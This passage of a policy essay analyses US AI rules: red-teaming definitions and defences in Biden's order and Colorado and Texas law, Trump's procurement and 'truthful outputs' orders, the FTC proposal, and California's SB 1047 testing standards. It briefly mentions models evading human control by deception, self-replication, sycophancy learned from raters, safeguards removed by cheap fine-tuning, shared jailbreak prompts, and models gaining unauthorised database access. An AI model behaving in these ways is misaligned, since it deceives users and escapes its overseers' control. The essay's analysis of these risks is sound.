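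That event suggests the breadth was deliberate. The order also required NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming, so NIST was responsible for working out the details.

The breadth of the definition created a problem for outside researchers. US law partly protects people who test computer security in good faith, including through an exemption from the copyright rule against bypassing technical locks. Geiger and Chopra pointed out that it was unclear whether the same protection covers someone who breaks a chatbot's guardrails to look for bias. The order's definition called both activities red-teaming, but it applied only within the order and could not extend an exemption in a statute. They also found discussion of independent researchers "glaringly missing" from the order.

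### What companies had to report

Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose a reporting duty on companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", roughly the general models capable enough to threaten national security. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial production for national defence. Until the Secretary set other criteria, the duty would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. At the end of 2023, Hacker knew of only a handful of models above even 10^25 operations, so the duty initially concerned mostly models that companies were still planning.

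These companies had to give the government their models' results in red-team tests based on NIST's guidance, and describe what they had done to meet safety objectives. Until the guidance existed, they had to include the results of any red-teaming they had conducted on these subjects:

- making it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them
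- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- the possibility that a model could replicate itself or spread

The developer with 2,000 biology questions would have had to report the results under the order's definition. If the order had used NIST's security definition, the developer could have withheld them, because nobody had simulated an attack on an organisation. The definition was in the operative text and changed what a company had to do. Its breadth helped the government here and shows no sign of having come from a misunderstanding of red-teaming.

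A bigger weakness in the duty was that the interim rule didn't require anyone to test. It covered red-teaming "that the company has conducted", so a company that had done none had no results to report. A stricter definition of red-teaming would have made this worse, because fewer tests would have counted.

The Federal Register text treated testing and repair separately, requiring companies to report both results and "associated measures". Its example of a measure, mitigations "to improve performance on these red-team tests", is less careful, because a developer could achieve this by training the model on the tested prompts, even if slightly different prompts still caused the same failures. But the same sentence mentions strengthening the model's overall security, so a company would have had difficulty arguing that a better score was enough.

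### NIST's guidance and the revocation

NIST had 270 days, until late July 2024, to produce guidelines and procedures for developers' red-teaming. It also had to write a generative AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and managing AI risks. NIST published the companion, the Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile, in July 2024. The Profile uses "red-teaming" much more broadly than NIST's narrow security definition does, and includes exercises by members of the public as well as by experts.

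The revocation ended the president's instructions to collect red-team results and write guidelines. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, now lists the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) as defunct. The order's definition of red-teaming lost its legal effect because it had applied only within the order. But NIST's published documents remained available, and state legislators had already begun to refer to them.

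### Colorado's defence, from draft to law

Colorado's 2024 law dealt with discrimination by AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. It included an affirmative defence, which let a company escape liability for a violation by proving certain facts.

Senator Robert Rodriguez introduced the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* on 10 April 2024. Under this first version, a company needed a risk-management programme that complied with NIST's framework or another recognised one, and it had to encourage feedback from users or business customers. It then had to discover the violation through that feedback or through adversarial testing or red teaming, cure it within 60 days, notify the authorities and show that it had mitigated any harm.

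Governor Jared Polis signed a looser version on 17 May. Under *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a company could also discover the violation through "an internal review process". It still had to cure the violation, but the defence no longer included the 60-day limit, the notice or the evidence of mitigation. A separate duty partly made up for this by requiring a company to tell the attorney general within 90 days if it found that a system it used had caused discrimination. The framework condition became stricter, because a company relying on NIST's framework now also had to follow the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, although it could use an equivalent framework instead.

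The Colorado General Assembly's bill page, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists nine successful amendments between 24 April and 8 May but doesn't give the reasons for them. The changes look like a concession to business rather than a technical error, since the legislators kept the requirement to fix the fault as well as find it.

Both versions used the terms red teaming and adversarial testing "as those terms are defined or used by" NIST, without defining them. In April 2024, three months before the Profile, NIST's definitions were mostly written for security. A test for discrimination wouldn't fit them, because it doesn't imitate an attack on an organisation's defences. But the words "or used" allow a wider reading. A court would probably have preferred that reading, because the law was about discrimination and the security definition would have left this route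 to the legal defence with almost nothing to cover. The attorney general could also have settled the question by making rules about the defence.

Colorado's legislators later abandoned this approach. They first postponed the law's main duties from February to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which contains no red-teaming defence. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be cured, the new law gives the company 60 days after notification to cure it. Companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly have no right to this period, and the cure provision expires in 2030.

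Most of the replacement, including the repeal of the 2024 law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay this. Read literally, the dates leave the 2024 law's duties and the defence to them in force for the second half of 2026, so the defence could matter only in a case about those months.

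### Texas leaves out the cure

Texas enacted House Bill 149 on 22 June 2025, according to AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)* (2025). Digital Policy Alert records that it came into force on 1 January 2026. The bill added a chapter to the state's business code, the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), which says a defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers a violation through "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing". The defendant can also rely on feedback, on following state agencies' guidelines, or, if the defendant substantially complies with NIST's Profile or another recognised framework, on an internal review.

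The chapter doesn't define any kind of testing or refer to NIST for a definition. The framework condition applies only to internal reviews, so a company that finds a violation by testing doesn't have to meet it. The defence also doesn't require the company to fix the violation.

A different section does deal with repairs. The attorney general must give a company written notice and can't sue for 60 days, or at all if the company cures the violation in that time and documents what it did. But on a literal reading, a company that ignores the notice and is sued still wins if it proves that its own testers had found the violation months earlier.

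A court might resist that result, because the same section makes a company liable if it violates the chapter and "does not cure the violation". Those words would mean little if a company could escape liability by pointing to a test result it had ignored. But the defence is worded as an exception to liability and does not require repair. In effect it treats finding a fault as equivalent to fixing it, which is a serious confusion for a law about testing. The drafters were not necessarily confused. They may have assumed that the notice procedure would take care of repairs, or they may have wanted a generous defence.

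### A one-day exercise that finds one fault

Suppose a company sells a language-model tool that ranks job applicants. Ten employees spend a day giving it pairs of CVs that are identical except for one detail. They find that the tool ranks applicants lower if they mention using a wheelchair. Assume for now that this is a violation in both states and that the attorney general takes action.

| Text | Discoveries that count | Must the company fix the fault? | Does the exercise earn the defence? |
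| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colorado bill, April 2024 | Feedback, adversarial testing or red teaming | Yes, within 60 days, with notice and evidence | Only if it is adversarial testing or red teaming in NIST's sense |
| Colorado law, May 2024 | The same, or an internal review | Yes, with no fixed deadline | Yes, if the company fixes the fault and follows a recognised framework |
| Texas law, 2025 | Feedback, any testing, following agency guidelines, or some internal reviews | Not under the defence | Yes, on a literal reading |
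| Colorado law, 2026 | Irrelevant | Yes, within 60 days of a notice, where a cure is possible | There is no such defence |

Suppose each text defined red-teaming more narrowly, as an attack lasting at least two weeks by specialists independent of the developer. Under Colorado's April bill, the company would lose the defence unless the exercise counted separately as adversarial testing or users had reported the same problem. Under the law signed in May, the company could keep the defence by calling the exercise an internal review. The definition would make no difference in Texas, because red-teaming is only an example of "testing" there, and a day of comparing CVs is a test.

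The meaning of red-teaming could have decided a case under Colorado's first draft, but it mattered little after legislators added internal reviews. A narrower definition would not fix the Texas defence. Adding the words "and cures" to that defence would help far more, because a company that found the wheelchair fault and kept selling the tool unchanged could no longer claim protection.

The exercise also provides little evidence about faults it didn't find. The tool might mark down older applicants too, and ten people could easily miss this in a day. Both states' defences refer to discovering "a violation". A court would probably take this to mean the violation in dispute, so a test that finds nothing would provide no defence. A defendant might still argue that finding one fault protects it against a claim about another.

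It is doubtful that the fault would violate Texas law. The state bans AI developed or deployed with intent to discriminate, and a worse result for a protected group isn't enough by itself to prove intent. If the wheelchair problem arose by accident in training, the company would probably have broken no rule and would need no defence. The defence would matter more if an employee had deliberately built the tool to reject disabled people and managers learned of it from the test. Without the defence, a court could impose a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation it considered impossible to cure. The attorney general could not seek a civil penalty if the company had not yet deployed the tool.

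Colorado's 2026 law changes the incentives again by requiring developers to tell their business customers about a covered tool's "known limitations", including known risks. The company that ran the exercise would have to disclose the wheelchair fault if it remained, while a competitor that never tested for it would not. But the competitor could still face a claim under the state's ordinary discrimination law, which gives it some reason to test.

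### Did later texts copy the order's definition?

Geiger and Chopra found that a draft memo on government use of AI from the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, reflected the order's approach. Neither Colorado nor Texas adopted the order's definition. Colorado referred to NIST's meaning in 2024 and dropped the term in 2026, and Texas used the term without defining it. Two states are too few to show what most American bills do, but they show that legislators could make legal consequences depend on red-teaming without using the only definition a president had given it.

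The Texas defence resembles Colorado's much more closely than either resembles the order. Both list feedback first, then adversarial testing and red-teaming, and finally an internal review. Texas legislators probably worked from Colorado's text or from a model that both states used. The important differences are in the conditions, where Texas dropped the cure and the reference to NIST's meaning, and attached the framework requirement to only one route.

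The advantage of Colorado's reference to NIST over copying the order was that NIST could revise its account of red-teaming as methods changed. The reference was also risky, because NIST is a federal agency whose priorities a president can change, as Biden did in 2023 and Trump did in 2025. If Colorado had kept the defence, new federal guidance could have changed who qualified for it without a vote by the state legislature.

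## How do US texts describe RLHF and AI constitutions?

American officials have made rules about the effects of alignment training mostly without naming the methods. President Trump signed two orders in 2025 that rest on a theory of how developers shape a model's answers, and his budget office wrote a memorandum to carry out the first. None of the three documents mentions RLHF or AI constitutions, and the only constitution they refer to is that of the United States. Readers have to infer what the drafters believed about training from verbs such as "encode", "manipulate" and "alter". President Biden's 2023 order is a better place to start because it was right about alignment training.

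### Why a model that refuses still counts

Biden's Executive Order 14110 defines red-teaming loosely but "dual-use foundation model" more carefully. In the Federal Register text, the term means a model that is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (pretraining is the usual example), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and works in many contexts. The model must also perform very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, or be one that "could be easily modified" to do so. The order's examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception.

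The definition's final sentence covers alignment training without naming it. A model meets the definition even if users receive it with technical safeguards that "attempt to prevent" them from exploiting its "unsafe capabilities".

Executive Order 14110 of 2023 counted a model as a "dual-use foundation model" even if it had safeguards that "attempt to prevent" users from exploiting its unsafe capabilities. This fits RLHF and constitutional AI, which leave most of a model's knowledge in place. A model that declines to explain how to grow a pathogen may still contain the explanation. The word "attempt" also leaves open whether the safeguards work. The order separately told the Secretary of Energy to build tools for evaluating models' dangerous abilities and to develop guardrails that "reduce" the risks.

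The last sentence could have changed what a company had to do, because it rules out an argument based on a model's refusals. Without it, a developer whose model refuses nearly every request about weapons could argue that the model, as sold, does not "exhibit" a dangerous level of performance. The government could reply that the model is easy to modify, since a little further training can undo its refusals. But a developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and lets nobody retrain them could answer that its users can't modify the model this way.

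A developer that filtered dangerous biology out of its pretraining data would be in a stronger position, because its model might actually lack the capability. Under the definition, companies therefore rightly got credit for removing a capability but not for hiding it.

The sentence had little practical effect. The interim reporting duty depended on the amount of computation used in training, which a model's refusals don't change. The sentence would have mattered once the Secretary of Commerce replaced the interim threshold with a test based on what models can do, but Trump revoked the order first. The floor of tens of billions of parameters would also have become outdated, since developers keep making smaller models more capable.

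### How the procurement order explains a model's views

Trump signed *Executive Order 14319*, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. It applies only to federal procurement, and allows agencies to buy only language models "developed in accordance with" two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars models from manipulating responses in favour of dogmas such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Developers must not "intentionally encode" partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

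The order opens with three anecdotes of models going wrong. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures, supposedly because its developer had trained it to put DEI before accuracy. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

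The first anecdote evidently concerns Google's Gemini, which drew such pictures in early 2024 until Google suspended the feature. Google said it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense, so the word "trained" is probably close to the truth. On that account, the training objective generalised badly, and no engineer need have decided that popes should be drawn inaccurately. A picture like this doesn't prove that training was the cause, however, because a company can get the same result by having software add hidden instructions to each request. It can switch those instructions off within hours.

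A model's apparent opinions have more sources than the order mentions. Some come from the pretraining text, and some from the people who compare answers for RLHF, who may prefer one side's phrasing without noticing. Others come from system prompts, filters and the written principles used in constitutional AI. The order's account fits these last three best, because people wrote them deliberately.

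The difference affects what a developer must make visible to users. One company might write a principle telling its model to mention systemic racism whenever it explains differences in pay. A second company might have no such principle, but its raters happened to prefer answers that mentioned systemic racism, so its model does so just as often. The first company has intentionally encoded a judgement and must make it visible to users. The second has probably encoded nothing intentionally. It might still be caught by the ban on manipulating responses, although "manipulate" also suggests a purpose. Two products that behave the same way could therefore be treated differently, depending on whether the developer put its preferences in writing.

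This isn't necessarily a mistake. Lawmakers often punish only intentional conduct, as Texas does in its ban on discriminatory AI, and a rule against every unintended bias would be impossible to satisfy. The anecdotes are rhetoric, and the operative sentence is narrower and easier to defend.

No known method makes a language model truthful every time, so training cannot fully satisfy the truth-seeking principle. The order softens this by directing the budget office to "account for technical limitations" and by requiring only that developers build models in accordance with the principles. But a later section directs agencies to write contracts under which the model itself must comply. A vendor that trains carefully for accuracy has developed its model in accordance with the principle, but the model still violates the principle if it invents a court case. If the agency terminates the contract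 after giving the vendor a reasonable time to cure the fault, the vendor must pay the cost of taking the model out of service. California's SB 813 had the same problem, because one clause covered a company's conduct and another covered its product.

In defining a large language model, the White House also wrongly credits "vast, diverse datasets" with enabling the model to respond to users' prompts. Pretraining on such data produces only a base model, which learns to respond to users mainly through post-training. The error makes little practical difference, since every chatbot an agency is likely to buy has been through both stages. The word "diverse" could cause more trouble, because the vendor of a small model trained only on legal documents might argue that its product isn't a large language model.

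### Which documents vendors must hand over

The order lets vendors be open about ideological judgements by disclosing the model's "system prompt, specifications, evaluations, or other relevant documentation". These are different kinds of evidence, and the "or" means a vendor can choose which to disclose. The budget office had 120 days to write guidance, which its director issued three weeks late, on 11 December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) changed the order's list of evidence.

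| Document | What it can show | Order, July 2025 | Memorandum, December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | Instructions the model receives each time it runs | One acceptable disclosure | Agencies may ask for it |
| Specification, such as a constitution | What the developer wants the model to do | One acceptable disclosure | Not named |
| Evaluations | How the model behaved in the tests chosen | One acceptable disclosure | Agencies may ask for bias tests and benchmark scores |
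| Model, system or data card | A summary of training, risks and often test scores | Other relevant documentation | Agencies must ask for it |

Agencies must also request the vendor's acceptable use policy, tutorials or similar help for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. They are not required to request anything else, and none of the required items has to reveal how a developer instructed its model to treat political topics.

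Under the optional list, an agency can also ask what a vendor did during pretraining or post-training that affects factual accuracy, which kinds of output the vendor's filters block, and how the vendor uses red-teaming to look for bias. It can ask about any training done abroad and about changes made to comply with a foreign government's regulations, which could include safeguards added for the EU AI Act. The agency can ask resellers what they have added to another company's model, such as fine-tuning or a system prompt.

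Specifications are no longer listed. The optional list begins with "such as", so an agency could still request one, and a vendor could volunteer it. But a contracting officer who follows the list item by item will not ask for Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec, which are the longest public statements of what those companies train their models to value. An officer who reads only Anthropic's system prompt, which is much shorter, will miss most of what the company wrote down. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to supply both the specification and the system prompt.

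Vought gives no reason for the omission. He may have thought that the training items covered it, or that model cards were enough.

The memorandum also wrongly lists system prompts under "Pre-Training and Post-Training Activities". Writing a prompt is not training. The error doesn't change what an agency can ask for, because the list names system prompts expressly, but it could mislead an officer about how long a vendor's answer stays accurate. A description of a model's training is accurate until the next version, while the vendor can rewrite a system prompt at any time after winning the contract. A footnote partly addresses this by suggesting that agencies consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds new features.

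One of the optional items Vought suggests, "prompt pairs" on political topics, actually tests behaviour. A tester might ask for the best case for a tax cut and then the best case against it, and compare the length, tone and number of refusals. Repeated over many topics, this can reveal a lean that is unintended and undocumented. But it measures symmetry, which is only one of the two principles. Where one party's claim is false and the other's is true, a truthful model will treat them unequally and may score worse for neutrality.

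Hickok (2026), writing on the legal site Lawfare, rightly objected that the memorandum lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny. An agency must get enough information to decide whether a model complies, but the memorandum doesn't require it to run tests or hire someone who will. It has to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and before it extends them at the latest. Vendors who resell another company's model may have little information to provide, because they depend on the developer's cooperation to get it.

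The result is a disclosure rule enforced through contracts. Agencies should label the relevant requirements as material to payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and the memorandum lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it. National security systems are exempt, although Vought encourages the agencies that run them to follow the memorandum where they can.

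### Does a model have "truthful outputs" to alter?

On the same day that Vought issued the memorandum, Trump signed *Executive Order 14365* (2025), which targets state AI laws. It directs the Secretary of Commerce to list onerous state laws, including any that require AI models "to alter their truthful outputs". It also tells the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides laws that require such changes. The reasoning is that a state that forces a company to make its model's true answers false is forcing it to deceive its customers. The order's only example is Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, which it says "may even force AI models to produce false results".

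The phrase suggests that a model's outputs are truthful until somebody interferes with them. This is untrue at the start of training, when the weights are random and the output is gibberish. After pretraining, it is partly true. The base model in Lambert's textbook named the right president but then went off topic, and the text that such a model learns from contains truth, error, fiction and propaganda.

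The law firm ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) makes this case at length against the FTC's later proposal. It mainly argues that no version of a model exists before engineers make choices about it, so there is no neutral starting point from which a developer could depart. It cites experiments in which a model that could name Tom Cruise's mother often failed when asked who her son was, a mistake that a program looking facts up in a table would not make. The firm also asked three chatbots for the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All three put Franklin Roosevelt first and included Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT gave the remaining place to Einstein while Claude and Gemini gave it to Henry Ford, and nobody could say which list was the truthful one.

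But the firm goes too far when it treats accuracy as something developers add only after pretraining. Pretraining teaches a model many facts, and later training can make it less reliable about them. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's confidence in its answers to exam questions matched its accuracy closely before post-training and noticeably less well afterwards. In the more familiar case of sycophancy, a model whose raters reward agreement can learn to endorse a claim it would otherwise have corrected. Training can therefore push a model away from the truth, but it is wrong to assume that the original model was truthful.

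The order can be read as comparing the model a company would sell if it were free to choose with the model a state's law makes it sell. On this reading, the law alters a truthful output if the first model gives a true answer to some question and the second must give a false one. The comparison doesn't require an original output, so it doesn't matter how many rounds of RLHF produced the true answer. A statute that made chatbots describe a bridge as safe after inspectors had condemned it would qualify, and few people would defend it. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the order, called laws of this kind "the appropriate target" and wanted to keep rules that only make companies disclose what they have done.

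The phrase makes sense on this reading, but it is hard to find a law that it describes. Colorado's 2024 law is a poor example. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, points out that the law never expressly told companies to embed bias. It required measures to protect people from discrimination in important decisions, most of which are not statements that could be true or false.

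The order treats an estimate and the decision based on it as the same thing. For example, a lender might use a tool that accurately estimates each applicant's risk of failing to repay, and approve anyone whose risk is below 15 per cent. If 70 out of 100 applicants qualify in one group and 50 out of 100 in another, the lender could shrink the gap by reporting a 17 per cent risk as 14 per cent, which would alter a truthful output. It could also shrink the gap without falsifying any estimate, by raising the limit for everybody, offering smaller loans to borderline applicants, or looking for better evidence about people with short credit histories.

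Reducing bias doesn't always reduce accuracy, either. ZwillGen gives the example of early facial recognition, which worked well for white men and badly for many other people because developers had trained it mostly on white men's faces. Better data made it both fairer and more accurate. But where two groups really do differ in what a tool predicts, forcing equal results can make its predictions worse, and supporters of the order would have a reasonable objection to a law that required this.

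The phrase gives developers no new duties, and state laws remain enforceable until a court or Congress overrides them, according to ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025). But the phrase could cost a state federal broadband funding. Under the White House order, states whose laws the Commerce Department lists as onerous are to lose part of their remaining funding, as far as federal law allows. A mistaken account of what a law does to a model could put a state on that list.

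### What the agencies did with the phrase

Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in late April that most of the deadlines fell on 11 March 2026 and that agencies missed them. The exception was a four-page recommendation to Congress for a federal AI law, which appeared in March and was closer to a list of priorities than a plan.

The Justice Department acted first, and it did not rely on the theory about truth. On 24 April it joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's 2024 law. According to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues at the law firm Jenner & Block, in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the department argued that the law denied people equal protection, both by compelling developers to discriminate and by letting them discriminate to promote diversity. That argument does not depend on whether models have truthful outputs. The firm noted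 that the department's press statement did not mention the task force Trump ordered it to set up for such cases.

The FTC published its proposal on 1 July, almost four months late, and it appeared in the Federal Register six days later as the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Two commissioners voted for it and none against. In its announcement, the FTC attributed the quoted phrase "truthful outputs of AI models" to Trump's order. It still used Colorado's 2024 law as its example, seven weeks after the governor had signed a replacement, though the old law remained on the books until January 2027.

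The commissioners' change improved the theory. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes their statement that consumers reasonably expect that "the objectives of AI systems are to produce truthful and accurate outputs". Developers choose a system's objectives, so this version of the theory doesn't require the model to have been truthful to begin with. A company is likely to deceive people if it steers a system towards goals they would not expect and doesn't tell them. Hallucinations, which are false statements that nobody intended the model to produce, don't count as deception.

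Moriarty, who once advised a former FTC chair, stresses that the proposal governs what companies claim about their models, not what the models say. A company may build a chatbot with strong political views if it discloses them clearly. This undermines the argument against state laws, because a company subject to Colorado's 2024 law could have obeyed it, told its customers so, and deceived nobody. The proposal accordingly contains little about overriding state law beyond the general rule that a state law gives way "to the extent it conflicts" with a federal scheme, and it does not establish that any particular law conflicts.

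He also doubts the legal foundation, because the commissioners have to infer a promise of neutrality merely from a company offering an AI system as a way to solve problems. In a case about International Harvester's tractors, which could spray hot fuel on their drivers, an earlier commission refused to treat silence as deception on such a general basis, because that reasoning would have applied almost without limit.

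ZwillGen's criticism bears more directly on alignment training. Under the proposal, a company risks a deception claim if it deliberately makes its system's answers worse to serve another goal. Developers use RLHF and constitutional AI to serve several goals at once, some of which conflict with giving users exactly what they ask for. The commissioners exempt cybersecurity measures and limits on speech that the First Amendment does not protect, which should cover a refusal to help someone commit a crime. It is less clear whether the exemptions cover a chatbot that declines to explain the chemistry of a nerve agent, since the same explanation in a textbook would be protected speech. The company's best defence is that users expect such refusals. If a court disagreed, the company would need to have disclosed them.

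A published constitution could help a company here, though it was probably not written for that purpose, because it states openly which objectives the developer trains for besides accuracy. But the commissioners want a disclaimer strong enough to change what consumers expect, and a very long document on a company's website would have trouble meeting that standard because few customers will read it. A short notice beside the chat window would do better, though it would say far less about how the model was trained.

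The proposal currently binds nobody. The law firm BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* describes a policy statement as normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can give, and calls it curious that the FTC asked for comments on one. The docket had received 40 comments by 20 July. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation submitted their *Comments* (2026) on 31 July, the last day. If the commissioners adopt the proposal, its most likely effect is that developers will disclose more.

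ZwillGen would prefer that the FTC rely on its existing rule that companies must have evidence for their product claims. A developer that advertised its chatbot as politically neutral would then need test results to support the claim, and paired prompts like those Vought recommends to agencies would be an obvious way to get them. This approach would not require anyone to decide what the model would have said without the developer's intervention.

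## What did California's drafts expect safety tests to prove?

In 2024, California's legislators considered asking developers for evidence that their largest models could not help anyone cause a catastrophe. This is much harder to show than a chatbot's neutrality, which a company can test by comparing answers. Legislators changed what the evidence had to show several times before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047. The law that followed in 2025, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks.

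### From excluding a danger to taking care

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, as Wiener introduced it on 7 February 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and others of similar performance. Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that the developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone make a weapon that causes mass casualties and doing $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

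A developer could make this determination in two ways. Before training, it could predict that the model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than some model that "manifestly lacks" hazardous capabilities. Otherwise, it could train the model under safeguards, including tight security and the ability to shut the model down, and test it afterwards. In that case, the developer had to specify in advance, in a written protocol, the tests and results that would be enough to exclude the danger.

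The drafters understood testing better than the word "exclude" suggests. A capability counted as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had retrained the model to bring it out, so a developer could not rely on the model's refusals. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April, also describes a rule that made a determination unreasonable if the developer overlooked a weakness in its testing that a comparable developer or a standards body had already identified. The developer therefore had to keep up with what the field knew, but did not have to prove that hazardous capabilities were absent. The benchmark route was weaker, because a general benchmark may not measure the skills an attacker needs.

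On 16 April Wiener renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption". Under that day's version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer "may" seek the exemption, whereas under the previous version it "shall" consider the determination. The standard of proof stayed the same. The new name was more accurate, since the old one sounded like a certificate that the model was safe.

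The California Legislature's text of 5 June changed the standard, requiring developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to one. The bill specified that this did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". Auditors use "reasonable assurance" for a high but not absolute level of confidence. Suppose experts attacked a finished model a thousand times, retraining it along the way, and never got useful help with a weapon. Under the February wording, an official could object that the possibility remained. The June wording let the developer reply that certainty wasn't required, though it didn't specify how many attempts were enough.

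Less than two weeks later, the exemption disappeared. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) sets out amendments for a hearing on 18 June that made every developer of a covered model assess that model's risks. The tests now had to give reasonable assurance that the model posed no "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling a critical harm, so a model with a dangerous capability might pass if its safeguards were strong.

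The last big change came on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote at the time in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that "reasonable care" had replaced "reasonable assurance" throughout. Developers no longer had to name specific tests before training, only to record them before release. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August and the Senate the next day.

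| Version | What the developer had to show | Standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 February 2024 | To escape the main duties, that the model had no hazardous capability and was not close to one | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" |
| 16 April | The same, but only if it wanted the exemption | The same |
| 5 June | The same | "Reasonable assurance" |
| 18 June amendments | For every covered model, that there was no unreasonable risk of critical harm | "Reasonable assurance" |
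| Final bill, August | That it had tested the model and chosen safeguards carefully | "Reasonable care" |
| SB 53, 2025 | That it had published a framework and followed it | Largely the company's own |

Under the California Legislature's final text, a court judging a developer's care would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the company followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. The duty had become mostly about conduct, so a careful developer could have complied even if its tests missed a capability, while having a harmless model would not have been enough for a careless one. But one clause still depended on the model itself. It would have banned release "if there is an unreasonable risk" of critical harm, with no express exception for a developer who had tested well and missed the risk.

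Fine-tuning posed a problem for all these standards. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that, according to OpenAI, a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 samples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. Leaked figures suggested that GPT-4 had been trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. Yet the bill held the original developer responsible for copies that other people had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations. The staff doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across that range.

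The final bill may have accidentally left the cheapest retraining out of its definition of a covered derivative. The definition includes a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost that "exceeds" $10 million. Read literally, it excludes a copy stripped of its safeguards for $500. The drafters probably carried the cost condition over from the definition of a covered model, where, Calvin explains, it was meant to spare people who fine-tune on a small budget from becoming "developers". The omission mattered less than it might have because the developer's testing procedure still had to address all post-training modifications, which under the bill included removing safeguards.

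### What a clean test result can show

As with any red-teaming, one success proves that a model has a dangerous capability. Repeated failures are weaker evidence that it doesn't, and statistics can show how much weaker.

Suppose that a model gives dangerous help with the same unknown probability *p* on every trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

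(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

With no failures in 1,000 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3 per cent. That allows up to about 30,000 failures in 10 million similar uses. The true number could also be zero, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

| Trials with no failure | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in 10 million uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
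| 100 | About 3% | About 300,000 |
| 1,000 | About 0.3% | About 30,000 |
| 100,000 | About 0.003% | About 300 |
| 30 million | About 0.00001% | About 1 |

Even these figures overstate what the test can show, because real trials are seldom independent. A developer may learn little more from a thousand rewordings of ten prompts than from ten trials, for which the bound is 26 per cent.

Attackers are harder to test for because they don't choose prompts at random. If one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards, a test of a thousand random prompts will miss it 99.9 per cent of the time. But somebody who finds it can post it online, and it may then work for everyone who copies it. New uses are also hard to test for, because a model that was harmless in a chat window may cause harm once a customer connects it to a company's network.

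The formula fits capabilities less well than behaviour. If testers don't know how to draw out an ability, even a thousand attempts are weak evidence of what a better team could get the model to do. Developers can sometimes show inability instead by testing the model on the easier steps of a dangerous task. If it can't do those, it probably can't do the whole task. So "reasonably exclude" was a demanding standard for a weak model, but not an absurd one.

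Ruling out hazardous capabilities gets harder as models improve. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by thirteen people led by Scott Singer, notes that models have now found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. The developer of such a model would struggle to rule out a hazardous capability in cyberattacks, although the threshold of $500 million in damage is high.

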